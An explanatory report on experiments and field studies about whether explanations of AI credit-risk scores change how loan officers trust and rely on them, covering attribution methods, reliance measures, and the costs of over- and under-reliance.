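# Do people trust an AI credit-risk score more when they can see its explanation before deciding?

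## What the loan decision-maker sees and how trust is measured

Credit scoring uses what a lender knows about an applicant to predict whether they will repay a loan. Lenders long used simple statistical formulas that anyone could check by hand. Many now use machine-learning models, a form of artificial intelligence (AI) that usually predicts better but is much harder to inspect. A person often still makes the decision. In a typical mortgage application described in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2026), an AI system screens the file and proposes approval or denial, a loan officer reviews the proposal and decides, and the applicant hears the outcome.

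The officer may see only the AI's prediction, or may also see an explanation of why the AI made that prediction for that borrower. Explanations are meant to help people follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers test this by showing the explanation to some people and withholding it from others. Their results are hard to interpret without knowing what participants saw and what the researchers counted as trust.

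### From borrower data to a recommendation

A default-risk model starts from a table of past loans. Each row describes one borrower and one loan, and records whether the borrower repaid. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, used a public table of 32,581 consumer loan applications with eleven facts on each, including age, income, years in the current job, the amount requested and any earlier default on file. About 22% of the loans ended in default. The model looks for patterns that separate borrowers who defaulted from those who didn't. It then uses those patterns to estimate the probability that a new applicant will default, which is the risk score.

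The facts must be ones a lender would have when deciding whether to grant the loan. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, built a similar model from 39,239 loans made through the American online lender LendingClub, and excluded everything LendingClub recorded after granting each loan.

Turning a probability of default into a recommendation requires a threshold. The system recommends rejecting applicants who score above it and approving those who score below it. Pratama and Tseng set theirs at 36.2%, which best balanced catching defaulters against raising false alarms in their training data. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, set theirs at 25% for a set of German loans from the 1970s, because they needed enough rejections to study. An applicant who scores 30% would be approved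 under the first threshold and rejected under the second. So a loan officer who disagrees with a recommendation may be disagreeing with the threshold rather than the score.

Pratama and Tseng tested their model on 6,517 loans that were not used to train it. Its recommendations were right for about 94% of them, compared with 78% for approving everyone. An officer who followed every recommendation would have approved 364 borrowers who defaulted but rejected only 40 who would have repaid.

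Officers may see the score as a percentage or as a category such as high, moderate or low risk. A percentage looks more informative, but officers may read a score of 23% to mean that about 23 in every 100 such borrowers default. A model can rank borrowers well and still get those percentages wrong. For Pratama and Tseng's model, a standard measure of the gap between predicted and actual default rates was 0.117, above the limit of 0.05 they had set.

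### What an explanation adds

The most common kind of explanation in credit risk is feature attribution, which splits a score into contributions from each fact about the borrower. Suppose a lender's borrowers have an average default risk of 12%. For one applicant, the size of the loan adds 9 percentage points, a short time in the current job adds 6, and a good income subtracts 4. The score is 12 + 9 + 6 − 4 = 23%. Without the explanation, a loan officer would see only the 23%, not the three contributions, which are usually shown as bars pointing left or right.

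It is hard to decide how many points each fact gets because facts interact. SHAP, the most widely used method, averages each fact's contribution over the different orders in which the facts can be added. Suppose the software starts from 12% and adds the loan size first, which raises the prediction to 19%, and then the short employment, which raises it to 27%. In the opposite order, short employment raises it from 12% to 16% and loan size from 16% to 27%. Loan size adds 7 points in one order and 11 in the other, so SHAP gives it 9. Short employment adds 8 and 4, so it gets 6. Income takes off 4 points in any order. Geng and colleagues write the model's output for a borrower as φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₘ, where φ₀ is the baseline and each further φ is the contribution of one of the m facts. With 24 facts there are too many orders to try them all, so the software has to use shortcuts.

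LIME, the other well-known method, makes many slightly altered copies of the borrower, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those predictions, giving the closest copies the most weight. When Pratama and Tseng applied both LIME and SHAP to their model, the two lists of the ten most important facts had eight in common, but the order differed so much that only one fact appeared in both top threes. Outright home ownership ranked first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP. These rankings cover many borrowers rather than a single one, but they suggest that the "main reasons" on an officer's screen depend partly on which method the lender uses.

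Feature attribution describes how the model reached its prediction, not what causes default. As Pratama and Tseng write, "Attribution to a feature is not attribution to a cause". The 6 points for short employment mean that this fact raised the model's prediction by 6 points. The same borrower would not necessarily be safer after another two years in the job, because short employment may simply accompany something else, such as thin savings. In Pratama and Tseng's own model, the lender's internal loan grade ranked second of seventeen inputs, while an earlier default on file ranked sixteenth. The attributions don't show that the grade already reflects the borrower's credit history, so an officer reading them could conclude that past defaults hardly matter.

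An explanation can also be example-based, showing earlier borrowers who resemble the applicant and how their loans turned out. A rule-based explanation gives a condition that the applicant meets, such as "loan above 40% of income and less than a year in the job: high risk". A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would flip the recommendation, such as borrowing $2,000 less.

Much of the 2026 work on credit risk concerns explanations in ordinary prose. The simplest way to produce them is to fill in a fixed template. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) compares such a template with texts written by language models, which connect the credit amount, the rented home and the length of the loan in a short account of how the prediction came about. The usual method is to compute SHAP values first and have a language model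 write them up. Cheng and colleagues find this approach appealing because a list of numbers does not connect the facts of a case into reasoning that a reader can act on.

The written explanation can be wrong about the model even when the score is right. Van den Bulck and colleagues gave five language models the three most important SHAP factors for rejected applicants and checked whether each text got the direction of each factor right. On the German loans, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 98% of the time, GPT-4.1 93%, and the small GPT-4o-mini only 60.5%. Most errors were what the paper calls plausible falsehoods. For example, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour in this model, but GPT-4o-mini always described it as bad, which is how it sounds. Pratama and Tseng describe a more extreme case from a very small language model. The applicant earned $92,000, wanted to borrow $92,000,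 and had a score of 94%. The explanation attributed the score to age, income and the purpose of the loan, all of which had lowered it, and left out the size of the loan, which had raised it most. One case can't show how often such errors happen. In Van den Bulck and colleagues' test, more expensive models were much more accurate, so this looks more like a problem with using cheap models than a permanent one.

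Language models identify the factors behind a credit-risk score much more accurately when they are given the attributions. Geng and colleagues found that three commercial models copied a supplied ranking of factors almost perfectly, with one wrong name in 3,000 outputs. When the same models had to name the top four factors from only the borrower's data and the score, they got fewer than one right on average, and about two at best when given two worked examples.

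Cheng and colleagues train a single language model to reason, write an explanation and only then issue a decision, rewarding the whole sequence when the decision is correct. A decision counted as correct when it matched the lender's actual approval or denial, regardless of any later default, so the model learned to agree with lenders. Loan professionals rated the model's explanations higher after this training than before it, but the ratings don't show whether the explanations would help them make better decisions.

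### Stated trust, accuracy belief and reliance

Researchers have measured at least three different things under the name of trust. Stated trust is what people report in a questionnaire, typically by agreeing or disagreeing with statements about how reliable or predictable the AI is. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants made 15 simulated loan decisions with each AI system and then rated it on a five-point scale. The average rating was 2.98 without explanations, 3.51 with basic explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. These ratings don't measure how often participants followed the AI, since someone could rate it 4 and still override it on half the loans.

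An accuracy belief is a person's estimate of how often the AI is right, such as "70 times in 100". Unlike a rating, it can be checked against the AI's actual accuracy. If the AI is right 80 times in 100, the estimate is 10 points too low, and researchers can test whether the explanation moved the estimate closer to 80 or further away.

Reliance refers to behaviour, and is judged by whether a person's final decision follows the AI's recommendation. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from trust, which they treat as an attitude to the whole system that develops over time. They argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. For example, a tired loan officer with many files left to review may follow an AI's recommendation even if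 she doesn't trust the AI.

People can also have good reasons not to rely on an AI they believe is accurate. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the belief that the AI is probably right from the choice to follow it. An officer who thinks the AI is right 80% of the time should still override it on a loan where she has better grounds for her own view. She might have private information, which is something she knows about the borrower that the AI doesn't, such as a signed contract for a new job.

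People's stated trust in an AI can differ from how much they rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed the AI's advice more, but the correlation was only 0.425, so questionnaire scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in following. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI terrible at mathematics but used it anyway, because there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning. Neither finding comes from lending, but they make it unsafe to treat questionnaire results as evidence of how people decide. Some researchers have stopped using the questionnaires. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured reliance instead, on the grounds that self-report scales are unreliable and people misread their items.

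Following the AI is good only when the AI is right. Following a wrong recommendation is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. An override is a final decision against the recommendation, and only the borrower's later repayment or default can show whether it corrected an error or made one.

### Showing the AI's output at the start, or after a first decision

Experiments usually follow one of two designs. In a one-stage design, the participant sees the application and the AI's output together and decides once. In a two-stage design, the participant decides alone, sees the AI's output, and may then revise. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical two-stage trial. Participants read a person's profile, make a yes-or-no prediction and rate their confidence, see the AI's prediction with an explanation, then predict and rate their confidence again. Raees and Papangelis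 (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people follow AI when they should. Twenty used a two-stage design and four used a one-stage design, with some using both. Twenty of the 22 also relied on lay people or crowd workers rather than people who do the job for a living.

A two-stage design lets the researcher see whether a person changes their decision after seeing the recommendation. When the first decision and the recommendation conflict on an approve-or-reject question, exactly one of them is right. The person can then keep the first decision or switch, and either choice can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

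| First decision | AI's recommendation | Person keeps the first decision | Person switches to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct override | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance |

Researchers use the top row to compute how often people keep their own decision when they should, and the bottom row to compute how often they switch to the AI's when they should. Guo and colleagues define reliance only for cases where the person and the AI disagree, as the probability that the person takes the AI's recommendation. When the two agree, reliance can't be observed, because an officer who meant to approve a loan, and does so after the AI recommends approval, may have relied on the AI or ignored it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes this limitation.

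A one-stage design can measure how often final decisions match the recommendation and how often they are right, but it cannot show whether the recommendation influenced a particular decision or the person would have agreed anyway. If the researcher randomly assigns people to see the score alone or the score with its explanation, the difference between the groups is a fair estimate of the explanation's average effect. This design also fits the question more closely, because people see the explanation before making any decision. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions involve no independent human judgment before the AI's output arrives, and that people who have already committed to an answer may cling to it. A two-stage experiment can therefore understate how strongly an explanation affects somebody who sees it from the start.

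It is less clear whether the choice of design changes results much. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants saw the AI's assessment immediately, and others saw it only after making a first guess. The original paper found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and thought that conclusion should be re-examined, because the best achievable performance had differed between the groups.

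In either design, showing the score and the explanation at the same time can make their effects hard to separate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by adding a stage. Its 27 participants solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation of it, and could revise their own answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was almost unchanged, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Confidence barely changed with the answer and rose only with the explanation. If the answer and the explanation had been shown together, the combination would have appeared to improve both accuracy and confidence.

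This result may not apply to loans, and it did not hold across all puzzles. When the same team tested verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test, using a one-stage design with 20 people per group, explanations by a language model raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. A written logical argument gives readers something to check, but it is much less obvious that a list of attributions for a borrower does.

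### One hundred loans

Suppose an AI gives the correct recommendation on 80 of 100 loans. Ana follows it every time and gets 80 loans right. Ben follows 72 of the 80 correct recommendations and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. He is also right when he overrides the other 12 wrong ones, so he gets 72 + 12 = 84 loans right. Ben relied on the AI less often than Ana, 80 times rather than 100, and made more correct decisions.

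Relying less on recommendations can lead to worse decisions. Carla also follows 80 recommendations, but she cannot tell good ones from bad, so she follows 80% of each kind. She gets 68 decisions right, from the 64 good recommendations she follows and the 4 bad ones she rejects. She would have gotten more right by doing what Ana did.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, of 80 | 80 | 72 | 64 |
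| Wrong recommendations followed, of 20 | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Total followed | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Right decisions | 80 | 84 | 68 |

Schoeffer and colleagues work out the general case. If the AI is right with probability *p* and a person follows a share *A* of its recommendations without being able to tell good from bad, the person's expected accuracy is *A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*). For Carla, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If the AI is right on 80 of 100 loans, a person who follows exactly 80 recommendations can get anywhere from 60 to 100 loans right, depending on which 80 they follow. A person who follows 60 or fewer cannot beat the AI, because at least 20 of their overrides must be wrong.

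The example also shows why over-reliance needs to be counted loan by loan. Schoeffer and colleagues sometimes use the word for totals, so that a person over-relies if they follow the AI more often than it is right. Ben followed 80 recommendations and the AI was right 80 times, so by that standard his reliance is perfect. Yet he made 16 mistakes that the totals don't show, following 8 wrong recommendations and rejecting 8 right ones.

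Guo and colleagues similarly split the loss into what people lose by following the AI too often or too seldom and what they lose by following it in the wrong cases. When they reanalysed an earlier experiment with law school admission questions, they found that participants had followed the AI somewhat too often, but that nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

If an explanation makes every recommendation more convincing, Ben might follow 76 correct recommendations and 12 wrong ones. His reliance rises from 80 to 88, and his stated trust may well rise too, but he still gets 84 decisions right. If the explanation instead helps him tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, he might follow 76 correct ones and 4 wrong ones. His reliance stays at 80, but he gets 92 decisions right. Measuring only how often he followed the AI would therefore make the first explanation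 look better, even though only the second improved his decisions.

Theory gives some reason to expect the useful kind to be rare. In Guo and colleagues' framework, a perfectly rational decision-maker who has the borrower's data and the AI's recommendation, and who knows how the two relate to repayment, gains nothing from an explanation, because it adds no new information. Real loan officers are not in that position. An explanation could show a loan officer that 6 of the 23 points come from a short spell in a job, when she knows that the borrower has just signed a permanent contract. Researchers can tell only from her decisions whether she then overrides the score in the right cases. Even a count of right decisions is a rough guide, since a wrong approval and a wrong rejection seldom cost the lender the same.

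## What too much and too little trust in a credit score costs

A lender usually loses more when a borrower defaults than it earns when a borrower repays, because it can lose part of the loan itself but earns only interest and fees. The cost of trusting a score too much or too little therefore depends on whether the lender makes a bad loan or turns down a good one, and on how far the borrower's real risk is from the level at which lending stops being profitable.

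### The break-even default rate

Suppose a lender earns *m* on a loan that the borrower repays and loses *d* on one that defaults. If the probability of default is *p*, the expected profit from approving the loan is

(1 − *p*) × *m* − *p* × *d* = *m* − *p* × (*m* + *d*).

Rejecting the applicant earns nothing, so the lender should approve when the expected profit is above zero, which happens when *p* is below *m*/(*m* + *d*). *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) applies the same rule to a bank that loses the whole loan in a default. The break-even default rate then depends only on the interest. It is 0.25/1.25 = 20% if the interest is 25% of the loan, and about 9% if it is 10%.

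A hypothetical loan earns *m* = $1,500 if the borrower repays and loses *d* = $6,000 if the borrower defaults, so it breaks even at a default risk of 1,500/7,500 = 20%. If a loan officer trusts a score of 10% and approves the loan, but the true risk is 40%, the lender loses $1,500 on average (0.6 × $1,500 − 0.4 × $6,000). If another officer distrusts an accurate score of 10% and rejects the loan, the lender forgoes an average profit of $750 (0.9 × $1,500 − 0.1 × $6,000).

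Each extra percentage point of risk lowers the expected profit on this loan by $75. A wrong decision costs $75 for every point between the true risk and 20%, so approving a borrower whose true risk is 22% costs only $150. A score of 10% for a borrower whose true risk is 18% costs nothing if the officer is only deciding whether to approve, because approval is the right decision at either figure. An explanation that helps officers notice a few badly wrong scores could be worth more than one that improves their judgment on many borderline cases.

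The calculation changes if the lender has limited money to lend. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) assumes that a lender who turns down one customer lends to another of average risk. If the average risk is 12%, that replacement loan earns $1,500 − 12 × $75 = $600. The lender should now approve only applicants whose loans would earn more than $600, so the break-even rate falls from 20% to 12%. Rejecting the borrower with a 10% risk costs $150 instead of $750.

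### Why the two errors need separate counts

Over-reliance and under-reliance on an AI can each lead a lender to approve bad loans or turn down good ones. A lender who over-relies on the AI may accept a mistaken recommendation to approve or reject a loan, while one who under-relies on it may override a correct recommendation of either kind.

| AI recommends | Officer decides | If the borrower would repay | If the borrower would default |
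|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Earns $1,500 | Over-reliance, loses $6,000 |
| Approve | Reject | Under-reliance, forgoes $1,500 | Avoids a $6,000 loss |
| Reject | Approve | Earns $1,500 | Under-reliance, loses $6,000 |
| Reject | Reject | Over-reliance, forgoes $1,500 | Avoids a $6,000 loss |

Two officers who each follow ten wrong recommendations have the same over-reliance, but they can cost the lender different amounts. The loss is $60,000 if all ten were recommendations to approve and $15,000 if all ten were recommendations to reject.

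Accuracy also doesn't reflect this difference. With the invented figures above, the 364 wrong approvals and 40 wrong rejections by Pratama and Tseng's model would cost $2,244,000. A model with 40 wrong approvals and 364 wrong rejections would be just as accurate, but its errors would cost $786,000, about a third as much.

Even separate counts don't show whether each decision was sensible at the time. If an officer approves ten borrowers who each have a 10% risk, on average one will default, and a researcher will record a wrong approval. The ten loans still earn $7,500 in total, so rejecting all ten to avoid that default would have been worse.

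How an experiment pays its participants also affects which applicants they should approve. If every correct decision earns the same bonus, approving earns it with probability 1 − *p* and rejecting earns it with probability *p*, so a participant who wants the money should approve anyone whose risk is below 50%. The break-even formula gives the same cut-off when *m* equals *d*. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) also derives this cut-off for classifying cases when all errors count equally.

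If a borrower has a 30% risk of default, the participant should approve the loan and will be right 70% of the time. The lender in the example should reject it, because it would lose $750 on average. If the AI uses the lender's 20% threshold, it will recommend rejection, and in seven cases out of ten the researchers will record a participant who follows that recommendation as over-relying. An experiment like this can show whether an explanation helps people predict who will repay, but not directly whether it would make a lender money.

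### Replacing underwriters with an algorithm

The three studies below measured what happened to real loans when lenders used algorithms. None of them varied whether staff saw an explanation, so they can't isolate its effect, but they show how much money can depend on whether staff follow a score.

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) provide the cleanest comparison in *Rise of the Machines*, a study of a large American auto lender that randomly sent each application to either a human underwriter or an algorithm. About 2 million applications from 4,000 car dealerships led to some 140,000 loans. The underwriters used the lender's guidelines to sort applicants into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The algorithm was a regression equation estimated from past loans, much simpler than many current credit models.

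Algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher loan profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting, in relative terms. In a 2021 presentation of the experiment, Jansen and colleagues reported that human-underwritten loans earned 26.4% of the amount lent, and the algorithm's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more. The algorithm's default rate was 1.6 points lower. The extra profit came partly from fewer defaults and partly from interest rates that were about 0.44 points higher.

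This lender could make money at default rates that would cause the one in the invented example to lose money. In the online appendix, Jansen and colleagues report that about 32% of the loans that had reached full term ended in default, but those loans still earned the lender about 27% of the amount lent. Defaults were most likely around two years into a loan, after many borrowers had made a good number of payments, and the lender could recover more by selling the car. The loss from a default was therefore much smaller than the original loan, so the break-even default rate must have been well above 20%.

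Human and algorithmic underwriting performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The algorithm did better on riskier loans and on complex ones, whose outcomes were hardest to predict. The difference was especially large for borrowers just under the lender's limit on loan size. Risky borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value needed an exception and had to pay a higher interest rate. Because lenders competed for these loans, an underwriter who wanted to win had a reason to favor risky borrowers just below the limit, who could be offered a lower interest rate. In that group, the algorithm's profit was 7.5 percentage points higher and its default rate after three years was 8 points lower, according to the 2021 figures.

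Pay seems to explain at least part of that pattern. Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, notes that underwriters received an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay tied to how their loans performed. Indarte also asks whether complex loans are easier to manipulate, which would make the gap on those loans weaker evidence about human ability than it seems. An explanation of the score might help an underwriter who finds a complicated file hard to judge, but it would do little for one who understands the risk and is paid for closing the deal.

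The algorithm replaced the underwriter in this experiment, so nobody had to decide whether to trust it. The results give a rough idea of what this lender would lose by ignoring its algorithm altogether. They don't show whether underwriters who saw the algorithm's output could have done better than the algorithm by overriding it in the right cases.

### An early test of letting lenders adjust the score

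*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) had addressed that question more directly with a field experiment on 428 lenders. The lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later, an arrangement called trade credit. They subscribed to Credit2B, a platform that used a neural network to give each customer a risk score and a recommended credit limit. At the end of November 2018, the platform gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit. An email encouraged them to use it when they had their own information about a customer. Both groups still saw the machine-generated scores and limits, so the experiment changed how easily lenders could depart from a recommendation but not the information behind it.

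Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than the other lenders did. Over the next two months, their payment defaults also fell by 13% more. "Default" here meant only that a bill had gone from current to overdue.

The improvement came mainly from private companies without social media accounts, about which the platform's model probably had little data. Costello and colleagues found no detectable benefit for publicly listed companies or for private ones with accounts. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, lenders with the slider ended up with worse payment records than the control group. Their total orders also rose much more than the control group's, so they may have accepted that risk to win business.

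It is less clear that private information explains the gains. Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, points out that the extra departures were concentrated among newer clients, although lenders should know their older clients best. Costello and colleagues reply that lenders investigate new customers thoroughly at the start. Sutherland also considers whether the slider worked by drawing lenders' attention to credit limits they would otherwise have accepted without much thought. The experiment has only two months of outcomes, so it provides little evidence about losses that take longer to appear.

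### When loan officers improve on the AI's recommendation

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies loan officers who see an AI's recommendation on every application, using records from a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. The company's AI made every decision from 2021 until mid-2023, when the company brought loan officers back. Officers now receive a report with a recommendation to approve or deny and a suggested amount, interest rate and term. They interview the applicant online for about half an hour and then decide.

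The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of them. The officers also lent more than the AI suggested, at lower interest rates and for longer terms.

To see whether this paid off, Chen and colleagues calculated the profit on each loan as the present value of the borrower's payments, plus anything recovered after a default, minus the amount lent. They then estimated the profit the lender would have made by following the AI, subtracted that from the actual profit, and divided the difference by the amount lent.

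Nobody can observe the loan that the AI would have made, so Chen and colleagues have to make assumptions to produce the estimate. They assume that a borrower with half the credit limit would have borrowed half as much, and that the borrower would have been just as likely to default on the AI's terms as on the officer's. For applicants the AI would have rejected, they assume that the money would have gone to other borrowers at the previous month's average interest rate.

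In their worked example, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, but the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower took 100,000 yuan, and the lender made 5,933 yuan in profit. Under the AI's limit, the borrower would supposedly have taken 50,000 yuan, for a profit of 3,491 yuan. They therefore credit the officer with the difference of 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount lent.

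But the AI's version of the loan earned more per yuan, about 7.0% compared with 5.9%. The officer made more in total only by lending twice as much, and the calculation assumes the other 50,000 yuan would have earned nothing. If the company could have lent that money to a similar borrower on the AI's terms, following the AI would have been more profitable. When Chen and colleagues assumed instead that borrowers would take the same amount whatever their limit, capped at the AI's limit, most of their results weakened.

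Officers raised profit by an average of 0.21% of the amount lent, or about 2 yuan per 1,000, but they reduced it on about 43% of the loans. The average gain is small and depends heavily on the assumptions, so it is weak evidence that officers add value overall, and the differences between loans are more informative.

| Feature of the loan | Difference in what the officer added, as % of the amount lent |
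|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention family support for the borrower | +0.46 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 |
| Officer approved the loan during the busiest hours | −0.23 |
| Officer approved the loan just before or after a holiday | −0.39 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | −0.48 |
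| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.00 |
| Borrower also has loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

The first three rows concern soft information, knowledge that is hard to turn into data, such as whether a borrower's son would help with repayments. The results suggest that such private information helps officers improve on the AI, although the effects are small compared with the variation between loans.

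Chen and colleagues treat lending in busy hours and around holidays as signs of mental fatigue. They interpret the document requests and the loans from other lenders as signs of algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount an algorithm even when it performs better. The AI should be better at assessing complicated debts, and the officers' screens flag borrowers who have them, so officers would do well to accept most of those recommendations. One officer told the researchers, "we have better judgement than the model". Still, none of these measures records what officers thought of the AI on a particular loan. Borrowers with several debts may be harder for people to assess, and the effect of document requests was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included all the other factors.

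Liu (2026), in a discussion also titled *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, worries most about the assumption that default risk would have been the same with the AI's loan. If an officer doubles a loan and the borrower defaults because the debt is too large, the calculation assumes the borrower would also have defaulted on the AI's smaller loan. The most damaging overrides would then look much less harmful than they were. Chen and colleagues got broadly similar results using only loans that didn't default, but that check leaves out the cases Liu is worried about.

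The records also cover only approved loans, because privacy law prevents the company from keeping data on applicants it rejects. If an officer turned down a good borrower whom the AI had recommended, that case is missing from the study. The company says this rarely happens. Losses of principal were also rare, so the study measures differences in profit and can't count wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately.

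In July 2024 the company began to judge officers on the default rate of their loans as well as on how many they approved. The benefit associated with family support rose from 0.20% of the amount lent to 0.79%, and the penalty for a shared home province shrank from 1.57% to 0.31%. But the penalties that Chen and colleagues attribute to algorithm aversion grew, and approving loans in the busiest hours, which had made no difference before, now carried a penalty of 0.60%. With more at stake, officers may have put more effort into their own judgment, including on loans where the AI's was better. The company changed the rules for everyone at once and reorganized its departments around the same time, so the new pay policy may not be the only cause.

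## Loan specialists shown a risk score without an explanation

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested what difference seeing an AI's score makes to lending decisions. In the experiment, 149 American loan specialists decided on some applications with a score and on others without one. The loan officers in Zhejiang always saw the AI's recommendation, so their records don't allow this comparison. The American specialists never saw the reasons for a score, so the experiment measures how much people gain from the prediction alone, which gives a baseline for judging explanations. It also tested whether a simple yes or no works better than a percentage.

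### Five ways of deciding on a loan

The participants were loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years' experience. After ten practice applications, each decided on 50 more, ten in each of five conditions, in random order. The applications came from Home Credit, an international consumer lender whose records show whether each borrower paid on time. Participants saw a simplified version of each application with eight facts: the loan amount, the yearly payment, the applicant's age, income and months in the current job, and three outside credit scores.

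The AI was trained on about 300,000 Home Credit loans and used all eight facts and many others. Its score was the chance that the applicant would repay on time, so a score of 70% meant a default risk of 30%. In one condition participants saw no AI output, and in another they saw the full score. In the other three they saw only whether the score was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%, in a message such as "Yes, this applicant's AI score is above 50". Before each block, they could read how well that kind of AI output predicted repayment. They also knew that 66% of applicants repaid.

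Participants earned $0.10 for every correct decision, whether it was an approval or a rejection, so they should have approved anyone with a better than 50% chance of repaying. They also estimated that chance for each applicant, usually once before seeing the AI's output and again afterwards. They made the decision itself once, at the end.

| Condition | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% |
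| Full score | 69.8% |
| Yes/no signal, 30% cut-off | 68.8% |
| Yes/no signal, 50% cut-off | 73.8% |
| Yes/no signal, 70% cut-off | 66.6% |
| Approving everyone | 66% |
| Always following the AI at 50% | 82% |

Participants did 2 points better with the full score than with no AI, but that difference could easily be chance, since the standard errors are compatible with anything from about 1 point worse to 5 points better. Part of the uncertainty arises because some participants got harder applications than others. After an adjustment for this, Dreyfuss and Hoong's figures imply a gain of 2.8 points, which is on the edge of statistical significance. So the score may have helped a little, but participants stayed far below the 82% they could have reached by following it.

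The 50% signal beat no AI by 6 points and the full score by 4, or by 5.7 and 2.9 points after adjusting for the applications. The lead over no AI is solid, but the lead over the full score is less certain. About a quarter of the participants came from Prolific, a general survey site, and some others came from the freelancing site Upwork. Among the 96 recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, the signal's lead over the full score was 4.0 points before adjustment and 1.8 after, and neither figure was significant at the 5% level.

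Participants also took 42.6 seconds per application with the 50% signal, about 3 seconds (7%) less than with the full score.

Most of the improvement over the full score came from fewer wrong rejections, which fell from 15.2% to 11.8% of decisions, while wrong approvals fell from 14.9% to 13.3%. Both kinds of error carried the same penalty for participants. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan would gain less than it would expect from the 4 points alone.

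### Where the full score helped

The full score barely improved overall accuracy, but participants did rely on it when it was clearly high or low. They approved 87% of applicants scoring 67% or more when they could see the score, compared with 77% when they had no AI. They rejected 87% of applicants scoring 33% or less when they could see the score, compared with 81% when they had no AI.

| AI's repayment score | Correct with no AI | Correct with full score | Correct with 50% signal |
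|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | 80.7% | 87.1% | 90.5% |
| 34–66% | 60.9% | 57.8% | 66.3% |
| 67–100% | 70.1% | 75.1% | 77.8% |

For scores in the middle, participants did no better with the full score than with no AI, and the small drop in the table could easily be due to chance. Participants with the 50% signal did about 8 points better in this range than those with the full score. At the top of the scale, the signal's lead is mostly luck, because both groups approved about equally often but those with the signal happened to see more applicants who repaid.

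Participants still often relied too little on the score, even when it was clear. Those who could see the scores approved 13% of applicants scoring 33% or less, none of whom repaid on time.

### Why less information can lead to better decisions

Dreyfuss and Hoong compare participants with an ideal Bayesian decision-maker, who gives each piece of evidence the weight it deserves. They prove that such a person does best with the full score, so a simplified score can't help them. In this experiment, the AI had already taken account of everything on the application, so a participant's own reading of it added nothing. The ideal decision-maker only had to approve everyone with a score above 50% and reject everyone else.

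Participants gave too much weight to their own judgment. Suppose a loan specialist reads an application and thinks the applicant has a 35% chance of repaying. The AI's score is 58%. If she averages the two figures, she gets 46.5% and rejects the applicant, when she should have given the AI's score more weight and approved.

Now suppose she learns only that the score is above 50%, and that such scores average 80%. Averaging 80% with her own estimate of 35% gives 57.5%, so she approves. She still gives her own opinion too much weight, but she can't tell a score of 58% from one of 95%, so she treats both as 80%. The same thing happens below the cut-off. If her own estimate is 70% and the AI's score is 42%, the average is 56% and she wrongly approves. If she knows only that the score is below 50%, and that such scores average 25%, she gets 47.5% and rejects.

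A yes/no signal can also make her decision worse. If her own estimate is 10% and the AI's score is 95%, averaging gives 52.5% and she correctly approves. If she sees only a yes, she gets 45% and rejects. The signal tends to help when the score is close to the cut-off and to hurt when an extreme score contradicts a strong opinion. Whether it helps overall depends on how often each situation comes up, so theory alone can't settle it.

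This argument holds for almost any way of misjudging the evidence, not just averaging, provided that a higher score never makes a person less willing to approve. In one version, people raise the strength of the AI's evidence to a power α, where an α of 1 is correct. With an α of 0.5, evidence that should multiply the odds of repayment by 4 multiplies them by only 2.

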